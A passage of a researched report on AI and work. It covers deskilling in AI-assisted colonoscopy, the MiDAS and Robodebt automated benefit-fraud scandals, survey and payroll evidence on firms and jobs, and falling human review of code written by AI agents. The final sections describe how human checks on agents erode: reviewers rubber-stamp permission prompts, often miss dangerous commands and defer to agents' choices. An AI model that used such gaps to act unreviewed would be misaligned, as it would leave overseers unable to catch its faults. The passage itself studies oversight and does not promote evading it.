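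The drop is large for such a short time, and it has several other possible explanations. Poland suspended its screening program on January 1, 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI who commented for Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), said the heavier workload could have tired or hurried the doctors. Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors might only have changed their habits.

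The patients may also have changed. In the second period, the detection rate with AI was 25.3%, below the original 28.4%, although that difference was not statistically significant. If the doctors had only become worse at working alone, the examinations with AI should have done at least as well as before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made less attentive. But a change in who came for an examination could also have lowered both rates. The result held after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, which is evidence against this explanation but does not rule it out, because at least a third of the records did not give the reason for the examination.

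The decline was also larger in the centers that had started with the highest rates, which would happen by chance if those centers had had a few good months before the program arrived. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination did not change.

Two other studies found no decline:

| Doctors and measure | Before AI | With AI | Without AI after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
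| Poland, 19 experienced doctors, adenomas | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors, polyps of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors, polyps of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian figures come from Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Their preplanned trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Their detection rate after losing it looks higher than at the start, but that gap disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, some of whom did only a few colonoscopies in the last phase.

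The Norwegian trial is better evidence than the Polish study because it removed AI completely and compared each doctor with himself or herself. But it does not rule out an effect of AI on skill. A fall from 28% to about 23% among the experienced doctors would still fit the data, so both studies could be consistent with a smaller decline.

At a Japanese hospital that put AI in half of its examination rooms, adenoma detection without AI did not decline over three years, according to *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025). Doctors who started with high detection rates got better at detecting adenomas without AI.

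The Polish researchers have since replied to their critics that they meant their study to generate a hypothesis. In the same exchange, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors who stop scanning every frame may be putting that effort into other things, such as reaching hard-to-see parts of the bowel. They want hospitals to schedule regular work without AI and to record how well doctors do with and without it. A 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

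The evidence for lost skill therefore looks strongest where people went years without doing the work, as the accountants did and the pilots did with navigation. The Polish doctors worked without AI on many days, so if the program affected them, it more likely changed how closely they looked than what they knew.

### Fraud findings without an investigator

In the accounting firm and the cockpit, a person was still there to check the machine, but Michigan's unemployment agency removed that check. In October 2013 it began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find people who had claimed benefits fraudulently. Until then, agency employees had decided whether a discrepancy amounted to fraud. MiDAS could find the discrepancy, send the claimant questions and issue the finding of fraud without any employee looking at the case.

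Claimants sued, and in 2019 a federal appeals court let their case go ahead in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*. According to the court's opinion, they alleged that MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' reports and could spread a person's earnings evenly over a whole quarter. Suppose a warehouse worker earned $6,500 in the first seven weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other six. Spreading the earnings evenly would assign $500 to each week, so the worker would seem to have hidden $500 a week while claiming benefits.

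The system then put a questionnaire in the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. Many claimants had stopped using those accounts because they no longer received benefits. The system found claimants who did not answer guilty of fraud. They had to repay the money with a penalty of four times the amount, plus interest, and the state could take the total from their wages and tax refunds.

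When the state later re-examined the findings, it concluded that 85% of the roughly 40,000 MiDAS had made alone were wrong, as were 44% of the roughly 22,600 in which an employee had played some part. The gap suggests that even a limited human check prevented many errors, but the two groups contained different cases, so the number prevented can't be calculated from it. An error rate of 44% is also very high. The employees were working on cases that the same system had flagged, and may not have seen much more than it gave them.

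Michigan also cut about a third of the agency's staff around the time MiDAS arrived, according to press reports. Unemployment was falling, so the agency might have cut some of those jobs anyway. The automatic findings continued for 22 months, until August 2015, and the state did not finish its review until 2017. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages, and the state agreed to pay $20 million, nine years after the first false accusations.

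### Robodebt

Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Its welfare agency had long compared the income people reported every two weeks with their annual tax records. When the figures differed, a compliance officer investigated and could ask the employer for pay records. This was slow, and the agency managed about 20,000 cases a year.

In 2016 Australia's welfare agency automated its checks of benefit recipients' incomes, a scheme Australians came to call Robodebt. The new system divided a person's annual income by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every two weeks. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and was unemployed in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every two weeks all year. If the person had correctly reported no income while on benefits, the system produced a debt. Officers had sometimes averaged incomes before, but the new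 system did it routinely, and people who disagreed had to find the payslips themselves, sometimes from several years earlier. At the scheme's peak, the agency sent about 20,000 letters a week, as many as it used to handle in a year.

The error rate is hard to estimate. In early 2017 the government acknowledged that about one in five people who received a letter owed nothing. But the larger problem was legal, because average earnings are not evidence of what someone earned in a particular two weeks. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of it.

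Some people inside the government understood the problem early. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that the law did not allow this use of averages, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, whose 2023 report called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal." In 2017 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, sent the department written objections. A tribunal also rejected debts based on averages that year, but the government did not appeal, so the question did not reach a court that could have settled it for everyone. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, almost five years after the lawyers' advice.

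The software in both cases did roughly what its designers intended, and the fault was in the rule. An officer with a payslip could have seen without any unusual skill that the average was wrong. In Australia, people with the skill and the information tried to correct the error but lacked the authority, so more training would not have helped them.

The accounting firm learned of its errors sooner, within months, from clients who could take their business elsewhere and a tax office that could impose penalties. In Michigan and Australia, the people harmed by the errors were often poor and had little power over the agency, and each error looked like recovered money. An organization that profits from its machine's mistakes may have little reason to look for them.

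### Which cases come to light

MiDAS and Robodebt are famous because they went badly wrong. Governments don't appoint royal commissions to examine benefits systems that work. If 100 agencies automate a check and five of them cause a scandal, someone who reads only the inquiries will see five failures out of five. The two cases show how an agency can do harm by removing a check and how long the harm can last, but not how often it happens.

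Lost skill, by contrast, goes unnoticed while the machine keeps working. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found their case by accident while interviewing accountants about automation in general. The firm had just withdrawn its software, and the accountants were struggling. Firms that keep their software don't find out whether their staff could work without it, and firms that do find out may prefer not to talk about it. There could be many more such cases, though most may never harm the firm.

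Publicity may also distort how people see the colonoscopy research. The Polish study drew far more attention than a study finding no change probably would have, and several of its weaknesses come from using records collected for other purposes. The Norwegian researchers, by contrast, tested whether AI would teach doctors something that lasted, and reported neither benefit nor harm once the AI was removed.

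### Computers that check people

Colonoscopy also provides the clearest examples of computers improving a check. The review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* describes a combined analysis of 28 randomized trials with 23,861 patients. Doctors who used AI had an adenoma detection rate about a fifth higher than those who did not, and they missed 55% fewer adenomas. Most of the extra adenomas they found were very small.

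The gain seems to be smaller in ordinary practice. In 17,604 routine examinations, doctors found adenomas in 29.5% of those done with AI and 27.3% of those done without it, according to *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*. The detection rate for advanced adenomas did not differ.

In these examinations the doctor still searches the whole bowel, and so gets practice every day, while the computer points out what the doctor may have missed. The aircraft warning system that Casner and colleagues had to disable for their experiment also watches for rare failures that people are bad at watching for, although it does not diagnose every fault. With MiDAS, the computer made the decision, and a person might or might not look at it afterwards.

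The same program can help one doctor and substitute for another. For *When AI Meets Expertise* (2026), Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues interviewed 13 Canadian doctors who had used AI in colonoscopy. Early-career doctors often responded to every alert and said the program made them less afraid of missing something. Mid-career doctors did their own search and used the alerts as a backup, after a long period of learning which ones to ignore. Most late-career doctors turned the program off because its false alarms distracted them and it seldom found anything they had missed. Researchers in some studies have counted 26 or 27 false alarms in a single examination.

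These patterns are preliminary because they come from so few interviews. If they hold, the doctors best able to judge the program's alerts are the least likely to use it, and the doctors who follow it most closely are still learning to spot polyps on their own.

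## How firms using AI have changed so far

Each of the Canadian doctors could decide how far to rely on the colonoscopy program, but a company has to decide for hundreds or thousands of people. At the end of 2025, most executives said that AI had not yet changed how many people they employed or how much each one produced. Researchers who studied startups and young workers found bigger changes.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so even the newest data cover less than four years. The definition of AI also varies between studies. Unlike an AI agent, a *chat tool* such as ChatGPT only answers what a person types, and the person decides what to do with the answer. Most of the studies can't show whether a firm uses chat tools or agents.

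### What executives said

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks helped recruit the executives in three of the countries. On average, 69% of firms used AI, ranging from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States. These figures include firms that used robots, driverless vehicles and older kinds of data analysis as well as chat tools. Only 41% of firms used AI to generate text.

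The executives also rated AI's effect on their own firm over the previous three years, choosing from five answers that ranged from a large fall to a large rise. More than 90% reported no effect on employment, and 89% reported no effect on sales per employee. When the researchers gave each answer a number (2.5% for a small rise, for example), the average effect on employment was about zero and the average gain in productivity was 0.29%.

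Executives expected AI to have larger effects over the next three years, raising productivity by 1.4% and cutting employment by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries, though 63% expected no effect on employment. British executives who expected cuts planned to make about two thirds of them by hiring fewer people, much as Cabot Bank had shrunk its exceptions department by not replacing people who left. American employees who answered the same questions thought AI would raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

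Executives know how many people they employ, and these panels have forecast their firms' sales and staffing fairly accurately. They have more trouble judging what AI caused. A manager who left a junior post unfilled because a chat tool could do some of the work may not have reported it as an effect of AI. The survey also did not ask how heavily each firm used AI, and the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

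American finance chiefs gave similar answers. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) draws on 734 responses collected near the end of 2025. Of these, 603 came from a survey that ran from November 11 to December 16, according to the Richmond Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026). The responses implied that AI would cut American employment by less than 0.4% in 2026, or about 500,000 jobs, with a margin of error of about 240,000. Firms with at least 500 employees expected to cut 0.7% of their jobs, while smaller firms expected to add a few.

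The finance chiefs expected more change in which jobs people held. They expected routine clerical workers' share of the workforce to be more than 2 percentage points smaller by 2028. When they described AI's effects in their own words, they mentioned AI replacing office and administrative work twice as often as improving it. For management, they mentioned improvement about seven times as often as replacement, so few seem to have been planning to replace managers with AI.

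Most firms' AI spending was too small to pay for a reorganization. The median large firm expected to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026 and the median small firm $12,500, mostly on subscriptions, services and training. The median per employee was $258 a year at large firms and $357 at small ones, roughly the price of a $20-a-month subscription.

The finance chiefs also reported bigger gains in output per worker than their own revenue and employment figures implied. Baslandze and colleagues think revenue may catch up later, as in the productivity J-curve. Executives may also overrate a tool they have just paid for.

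S&P Global found that the share of firms blaming AI for job losses in the past year was 5 percentage points higher than the share crediting it with job gains. That result may still be consistent with these surveys, because the difference would be 5 points if, for example, 8% of firms reported losses, 3% reported gains and 89% reported no change.

These answers may go out of date quickly. In early 2025, 61% of British firms used AI, and their executives expected it to cut 0.8% of their jobs over three years. By the winter, 71% used it and executives expected a 1.4% cut. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat the four surveys twice a year from 2026.

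### An experiment with 515 startups

Surveys can't show whether a firm would gain by reorganizing around AI, because firms that do so may have been better run already. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) avoided this problem by randomly choosing which startups learned how to reorganize.

The 515 startups were taking part in a three-month accelerator, a program that trains new companies and introduces them to investors. All of them received access to leading AI models, credits to pay for using them and technical training, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. The credits were worth about $25,000, and the training included lessons on building agents, according to Buteau's summary of the experiment. For a separate hour each week, 255 startups studied companies that had reorganized their work around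 AI, while the other 260 had ordinary business lessons, such as how to define their ideal customer.

FazeShift collects the money that customers owe to other businesses, whereas Ford's accounts payable department paid the money that Ford owed. Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI* describes the usual collection process as eight steps in which clerks carry data between a spreadsheet, accounting software, bank websites and email. An AI tool that drafted the emails would leave the clerk doing the rest. FazeShift instead had AI pull the records, match the payments and send the emails, and people handled only the cases that the system flagged. This is close to what Demirer and colleagues call an AI chain.

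By the end of the program, the startups that had studied such examples had found an average of 8.8 uses for AI, 44% more than the other group's 6.1. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to have paying customers, and had 1.9 times as much revenue. They wanted 39.5% less outside capital, but their demand for labor was no different.

The revenue figure is a poor measure of how a typical startup did, because most of the gain came from the top tenth. Suppose each group has ten startups, nine of which earn $1,000 each. If the tenth earns $11,000 in one group and $29,000 in the other, total revenue is 1.9 times as high in the second group ($38,000 against $20,000), even though the other nine startups in each group earn the same.

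The fall in capital, about $220,000, was in what founders planned to raise, so investors might still have had to put in more money later. Founders also reported some of the results themselves, over only ten weeks. The median team had four people, and a founder can reorganize a team that small quickly, without removing a layer of management or persuading a department to give up its work.

Still, both groups had the same models and the same technical training, so access to AI can't explain the difference. At least for new companies, working out where AI fits into the work seems to be a separate obstacle from getting access to it. This may be one reason older firms take years to redesign jobs after they buy a machine.

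### Startups built around AI

*AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) examines how companies built around AI develop as they grow. It compares them with other startups of the same age in the same industry, using workforce records that show people's roles and seniority. The sample consists of startups from Y Combinator, a well-known accelerator, and other American startups that received their first venture funding between 2020 and 2024.

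The AI startups in the Y Combinator group were 25% smaller. Their staff shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15% smaller, their share of engineers was 13% larger, and their hierarchy was half a seniority level flatter. In the larger group of venture-funded startups, the size difference was only 12%, according to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*.

The difference in size between AI startups and other startups is much smaller than a simple count suggests. Y Combinator's AI startups had about 13 workers on average and its other startups had 42, a gap of almost 70%. Most of that gap disappeared once Kim and Koning compared startups of the same age and industry.

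With fewer managers, each one could supervise more people. If 10% of an ordinary startup's staff are managers, there are nine other workers for each manager. If that share were 15% smaller, or 8.5%, there would be almost eleven. But small companies need proportionally fewer managers, so part of the decline may come from firms having fewer people.

Kim and Koning also tested whether the AI startups were smaller because their staff used AI or because they sold it. Job advertisements at AI startups mentioned AI tools such as coding assistants about 2.6 times as often as those at other startups, but these mentions were not associated with a smaller staff after the researchers controlled for other factors. Startups that built AI into their product, however, had about ten fewer workers than similar companies. In services such as healthcare and media, AI startups had about 30% as many staff as other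 startups.

A tutoring company that sells a program needs fewer people than one that employs tutors, however each is organized. The AI startups' smaller staffs therefore come partly from selling a different product, and a company that gives its tutors a chat tool should not expect to shrink as much. The results are also correlations. Investors valued the AI startups about as highly as the larger ones, which Kim and Koning take to mean that each employee created more value, but those valuations also reflect investors' hopes for AI.

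Total employment need not fall when companies get smaller, if there are more of them. UNC Kenan-Flagler (2026) quotes researchers who found that investors were backing more startups with less money each, while younger employees of existing startups exposed to generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) were worse off. One of the researchers, Simintzi, described the result as "not more jobs, but more firms".

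### Productivity at public companies

Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, found that AI investment also paid off in larger and older companies, though slowly. They used 15 years of data on American public companies and measured investment by how many employees had AI skills.

Companies that added AI specialists faster between 2018 and 2024 also raised their productivity faster, but researchers found no such link in the decade before. Long (2026) reports in *Fact of the Week* that sales per worker grew an extra 6.2 percentage points over the six years at companies whose share of AI workers grew one standard deviation faster, which is roughly the gap between an average company and a fairly fast adopter. For example, if sales per worker rose from $200,000 to $220,000 at the average company, they would have reached about $232,000 at the faster adopter.

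Babina and colleagues trace the productivity gains to *organization capital*, lasting knowledge that belongs to one firm, such as its procedures, data and systems. From job descriptions, they estimate that 58% of AI jobs helped to build it, compared with 31% of other jobs. Babina explains in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that the gains came from those AI jobs, grew over several years and were largest at firms that had started with little organization capital.

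This resembles what Brynjolfsson and Hitt inferred about computers, except that Babina and colleagues have some direct evidence of the work that went with the technology. That evidence is limited because job descriptions show what companies hired people to do, but not whether the new procedures worked or changed who reported to whom. Babina and colleagues checked that earlier productivity trends did not explain the result, but a company that did well after 2018 for other reasons could also have afforded more AI specialists. Most of the six years came before ChatGPT, so much of the gain must come from older kinds of AI.

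### The dispute over entry-level jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen started the best-known argument about AI and jobs with *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025, revised August 2026). They use payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for about one in six American workers, and sort occupations by how much of the work AI could do.

They find no widespread loss of jobs. But by June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with other occupations. Experienced workers showed no such gap. The gap arose mostly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. The losses were largest in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them with those tasks.

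Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of young workers fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the less exposed ones. The 19% is the relative difference between the two (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). About half of it therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, where some of the new jobs may have gone to young people who would otherwise have applied for work in the most exposed ones.

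Fortune (2026) reports that critics offered other explanations for the employment gap for young workers, including high interest rates, excessive hiring by technology firms during the pandemic, and remote work. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they control for exposure to interest rates and remote work. The gap also kept growing long after interest rates had peaked.

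They acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used, and that the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. They call the results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

This method is limited because it compares occupations without knowing which employers use AI. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025, last revised in May 2026) compares firms instead, using résumés and job advertisements for more than 280,000 American firms. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm has advertised for somebody to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. They made up 3.7% of the firms but had about 16% of the jobs.

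From 2015 until early 2023, junior employment followed the same trend at firms that adopted AI as at other firms. It then fell at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment stayed on its earlier trend. Most of the fall in junior employment came from slower hiring, as in the payroll data.

Hosseini and Lichtinger also found evidence that firms adopting AI redesigned jobs. After 2023, tasks that AI could do became less common in these firms' advertisements for junior jobs but not in those for senior jobs. The advertisements showed little sign that juniors with AI were taking over part of their seniors' work, which some economists had expected them to do.

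The decline began surprisingly early, within months of ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for work they expected AI to do soon. In that case the redesign lag is negative, as it was in Cabot Bank's exceptions department. But Cabot's managers knew what check images could do when they redesigned the jobs, whereas firms in early 2023 were guessing what AI would be able to do. If they overestimated it, junior hiring may recover. Something else may instead have made large, technically ambitious firms hire fewer juniors that year. The researchers tested for an effect of interest rates and found none, but they can't exclude every such cause.

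The definition of an adopter also misses firms whose staff use chat tools without any formal project. This probably makes the measured effect too small, because some firms in the comparison group were using AI too.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked Danish surveys on chatbot use to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found no effect on either, for workers or for workplaces, and their estimates ruled out changes larger than 2%. However, most employers in exposed occupations had started using chatbots, and workers had new tasks in producing content, fitting AI into existing work, and overseeing it.

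The Danish and American results conflict less than they seem to. If 8% of a workplace's staff are aged 22 to 25 and their number falls by 19%, total employment drops by about 1.5%, which the Danish estimates don't rule out. The Danish study also covers only the first two years, and Danish employers may behave differently from American ones.

The slower hiring of young Americans in jobs exposed to AI looks real, since researchers found it in both payroll records and résumés. It is still unclear how much of the slowdown AI caused, and the best reason for doubt is that the hiring gap shrinks with education. If the slowdown lasts, fewer people will learn the work that they may later have to check.

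### Layoffs and management layers

By contrast, companies have been quick to name AI as a reason for layoffs. HCAMag lists eleven employers that cut jobs while adopting AI. Block, which owns the payment service Square, went from more than 10,000 employees to just under 6,000, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that a much smaller team with "intelligence tools" could do more. Salesforce cut 4,000 customer support jobs, and its chief executive, Marc Benioff, also gave AI as the reason.

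Most entries on the list give job counts and do not mention layers of management. Air Canada is an exception, since it laid off middle managers as part of an effort to streamline with digital and AI tools. For Amazon, the list gives only a total of up to 30,000 corporate jobs, but the company said it aimed to have fewer layers both when it announced 14,000 of these cuts in October 2025 and when it announced 16,000 in January 2026.

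The list pairs Amazon's cuts with a remark by its chief executive, Andy Jassy, that AI would let the company do some jobs with fewer people. But when investors asked Jassy about the October layoffs, he said they were not really about money or, for the time being, AI. He blamed the company's culture and the layers it had added while growing quickly. Both statements could be true, since a company can remove surplus managers now and expect AI to replace some workers later.

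Other companies on the list also had reasons besides AI. Block had fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019, so its cut partly reverses several years of rapid hiring. UPS, which is cutting nearly 48,000 jobs, had agreed to cut the number of parcels it carries for Amazon, its largest customer, by more than half. When explaining job cuts to investors, a chief executive may prefer to cite AI rather than overhiring or lost business.

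If AI were the main reason for removing managers, we would expect it to have taken over some of the managers' tasks before the cuts, such as answering workers' questions or checking their work. None of these announcements includes that kind of detail. Firms can cut layers of management for other reasons while they are buying new technology, as Guadalupe and Wulf found for the 1990s.

The broader data don't yet show AI removing managers from established firms. The finance chiefs expected little change in the number of managerial jobs, and senior employment held up at the AI-adopting firms Hosseini and Lichtinger studied. But "senior" includes many people who manage nobody, and both sources stop at the end of 2025 or earlier, before some of the largest cuts.

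### New firms, old firms and agents

New and established firms that use AI heavily both have fewer juniors. Established firms kept their senior staff, so they became more top-heavy, while AI startups also have fewer managers. Startups can avoid creating a layer of management in the first place, without having to dismiss or reassign people as an established firm would. New factories had a similar advantage over steam-powered ones when electric motors arrived.

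Part of the contrast may also come from the kinds of AI the researchers measured:

| Study | Firms | AI measured | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues | All sizes, four countries | Any of several kinds, most often text generation | To January 2026 |
| Baslandze and colleagues | All sizes, US | Any AI spending, mostly subscriptions and services | Late 2025 |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workplaces | Chatbots | First two years of ChatGPT |
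| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Mostly larger firms among adopters, US | Formal projects with generative AI | To 2025 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | ADP's clients, US | How much of an occupation AI could do | To June 2026 |
| Babina and colleagues | Public companies, US | Employees with AI skills | To 2024 |
| *Mapping AI into Production* | New startups, worldwide | AI models, with training in building agents | Ten weeks |
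| Kim and Koning | Startups, US and Y Combinator | AI as the core of the business | Startups from 2020–2024 |

None of these studies isolates the effect of agents. The Danish results come from chatbots, so we can learn little from them about software that can finish a whole piece of work. The startup experiment comes closest, because companies like FazeShift gave AI a sequence of steps, but the founders could also use chat tools, and the researchers counted both kinds of use.

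Nielsen says AI became the main way of writing software in the last week of 2025, and that programmers have since moved toward deciding what to build, dividing the work among agents and judging the results. Most of the executives in the two large surveys had answered by that week, so their reports of little change describe a period when few firms had handed whole workflows to agents.

The American payroll data cover the first half of 2026, so they offer an early, rough test of whether agents sped up the loss of entry-level jobs. The gap for young workers reached 15% in the 32 months to July 2025, or about 5.6 points a year, then grew by 4 points in the next 11 months, or about 4.4 points a year. On these figures, the gap did not widen faster as agents spread, but they come from different versions of the data, and a firm that began using agents in January may not have changed its hiring by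 June.

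## Human review of work done by AI agents

Programmers gave whole tasks to agents earlier than people in most other professions, and their tools record who wrote each change, who read it and whether the reader commented. Software development therefore offers the best evidence so far of what happens to verification when agents do much of the work.

A programmer normally submits a change as a *pull request*, which a colleague reads before anyone merges it into the product. The colleague may catch mistakes and also learns how that part of the code works.

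### Reviewing twice as much code

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company gave its engineers a year to use AI to double the number of pull requests each of them merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labeled about 90% of them as written by AI.

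He and colleagues attribute a gain of about 50% to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred for everyone at once in early 2026, so they can't tell whether AI caused it.

The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The company filled the gap mostly with AI programs that review code:

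| Share of pull requests with | At first | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A human review that included a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only a human approval, without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| No human review | 11% | 32% |
| A review by an AI program | About 19% | About 84% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. Based on these shares, the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

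He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month and found that those written by AI were as likely to get a human review as the others. The AI-written ones also drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merge. Human review became rarer for all code because the company changed its process, first by adding AI reviewers and later by approving some changes automatically.

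Code quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. Developers who adopted AI submitted more reverts, but reverts did not make up a larger share of their pull requests. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature.

But developers can revert a faulty change only after someone notices the fault. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes a month, 30 of them have serious faults, and developers notice and revert 20. The revert rate is 2%, and 10 faulty changes remain. With AI, the company merges 3,000 changes a month, of which 90 have serious faults. Its developers know the code less well and revert only 45. The revert rate has fallen to 1.5%, but 45 faulty changes remain.

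Developers also often patch a fault instead of undoing the change that caused it, and code that nobody understands may not cause trouble for years. He and colleagues accept that their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. They treat the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right.

The company had no cap on AI spending and wrote a lot of new code, which is where AI helped most, so its gains are probably larger than a typical firm's. Review declined less in public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers more than 2,000 public projects from 224 organizations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, the same share as in early 2024, before agents were in use. The typical review rate for AI-written pull requests was 8.1 percentage points lower.

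That gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for most of it. The review rate fell below 30% for contributors who run fleets of agents. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, so agents can't explain all of the difference between them and everyone else.

### More code, slightly more software

Review is one of several human steps between writing code and getting it to users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. With all the tools up to autonomous agents, developers saved 180% more batches of changes and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases, the finished versions that people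 can install.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 (zero would mean that one cannot replace the other at all). For a single stage that gives equal weight to both, an assumption made here to keep the numbers simple, this means:

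output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and human effort both start at 1, output is 1. Tripling the code while human effort stays the same raises output to 1.24. Unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26, because people still have to review and release what the agents write.

They inferred the bottleneck from the pattern of gains, without watching reviewers at work. Teams might also be putting more into each release, which a count of releases would miss. But other evidence also points to a bottleneck. In four app stores, the number of new apps generally rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

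When agents write more than a firm's people can review, the firm may let the work queue up or review less of it. The company that He and colleagues studied did both.

According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, AI generates three quarters of Google's new code and human developers then review it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant overall acceleration of the company's AI research. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. That figure doesn't measure how often people review code, because someone can steer an agent by telling it what to build without reading what it wrote.

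Reading everything that AI agents write may already be impractical. Fortin (2026), in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*, summarizes Anthropic's study of its own staff. By August 2026, the agents employees had started were working six hours for every hour of human work. Even non-technical staff would have needed more than half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Fortin was writing for a company that sells AI software, but the figures come from Anthropic.

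### Approving without looking

People also check agents' work while it is in progress. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of these requests. By August the figure was 97%, and users had turned the requests off from the start in a quarter of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

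Most commands that AI agents ask to run are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reviewing them. To test whether people do, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the tester was asked to approve a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

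The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the automated check let through, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. They caught 5% of the commands the check missed, compared with 15% (137 of 937) of those it blocked. This suggests that people and the check tend to overlook the same things, although six is a small number.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so programmers may be more careful with their employer's systems. Anthropic was also explaining why it had decided to replace the requests with the automated check. Still, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak give the same reason for a similar check in Cursor, a competing tool. They say people stop reading the requests carefully after seeing enough of them.

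People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. When Claude Code presented a plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time. Experienced users also supervise differently. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same period, the share of steps in which they interrupted the agent rose from 5% to 9%. Stepping in more often instead of approving each action may be a better use of their time.

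A reviewer can also read an agent's proposal without judging it independently. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favor, and the analysts went with it 86% of the time. Such analyses often allow more than one reasonable choice, so the analysts were not necessarily wrong. But an employer who relied on them for a second opinion would mostly have received the agent's opinion.

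### When checking costs more than doing

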